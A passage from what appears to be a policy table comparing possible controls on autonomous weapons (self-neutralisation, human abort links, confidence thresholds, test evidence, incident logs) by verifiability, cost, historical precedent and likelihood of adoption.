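| Target types | Partly, by testing, until the next update | Low for anti-tank weapons, high if soldiers are targets | Mine Ban Treaty | Wide acceptance, except where the threat is greatest |
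| Self-neutralisation | Yes, by opening the fuse and counting duds | Low | 1996 mine rules and the M85 | The likeliest change, with more failures than makers promise |
| Human approval or abort link | Hardly, without new hardware | High under jamming | Spider | Possible in peacetime purchases, fragile in war |
| Confidence threshold | No | Missed targets | NATO's 2009 air strike rules | Commanders may raise it after publicised deaths, and can quietly lower it |
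| Test evidence | Only with independent trials or published data | Money and time | The M85 trials and the US 1 per cent standard | Good chance with buyers, weak if the owner marks its own test |
| Logs and incident reports | Only if the army shares them | Low to record, higher to disclose | Baton rounds in Northern Ireland | Armies keep records but seldom publish them |
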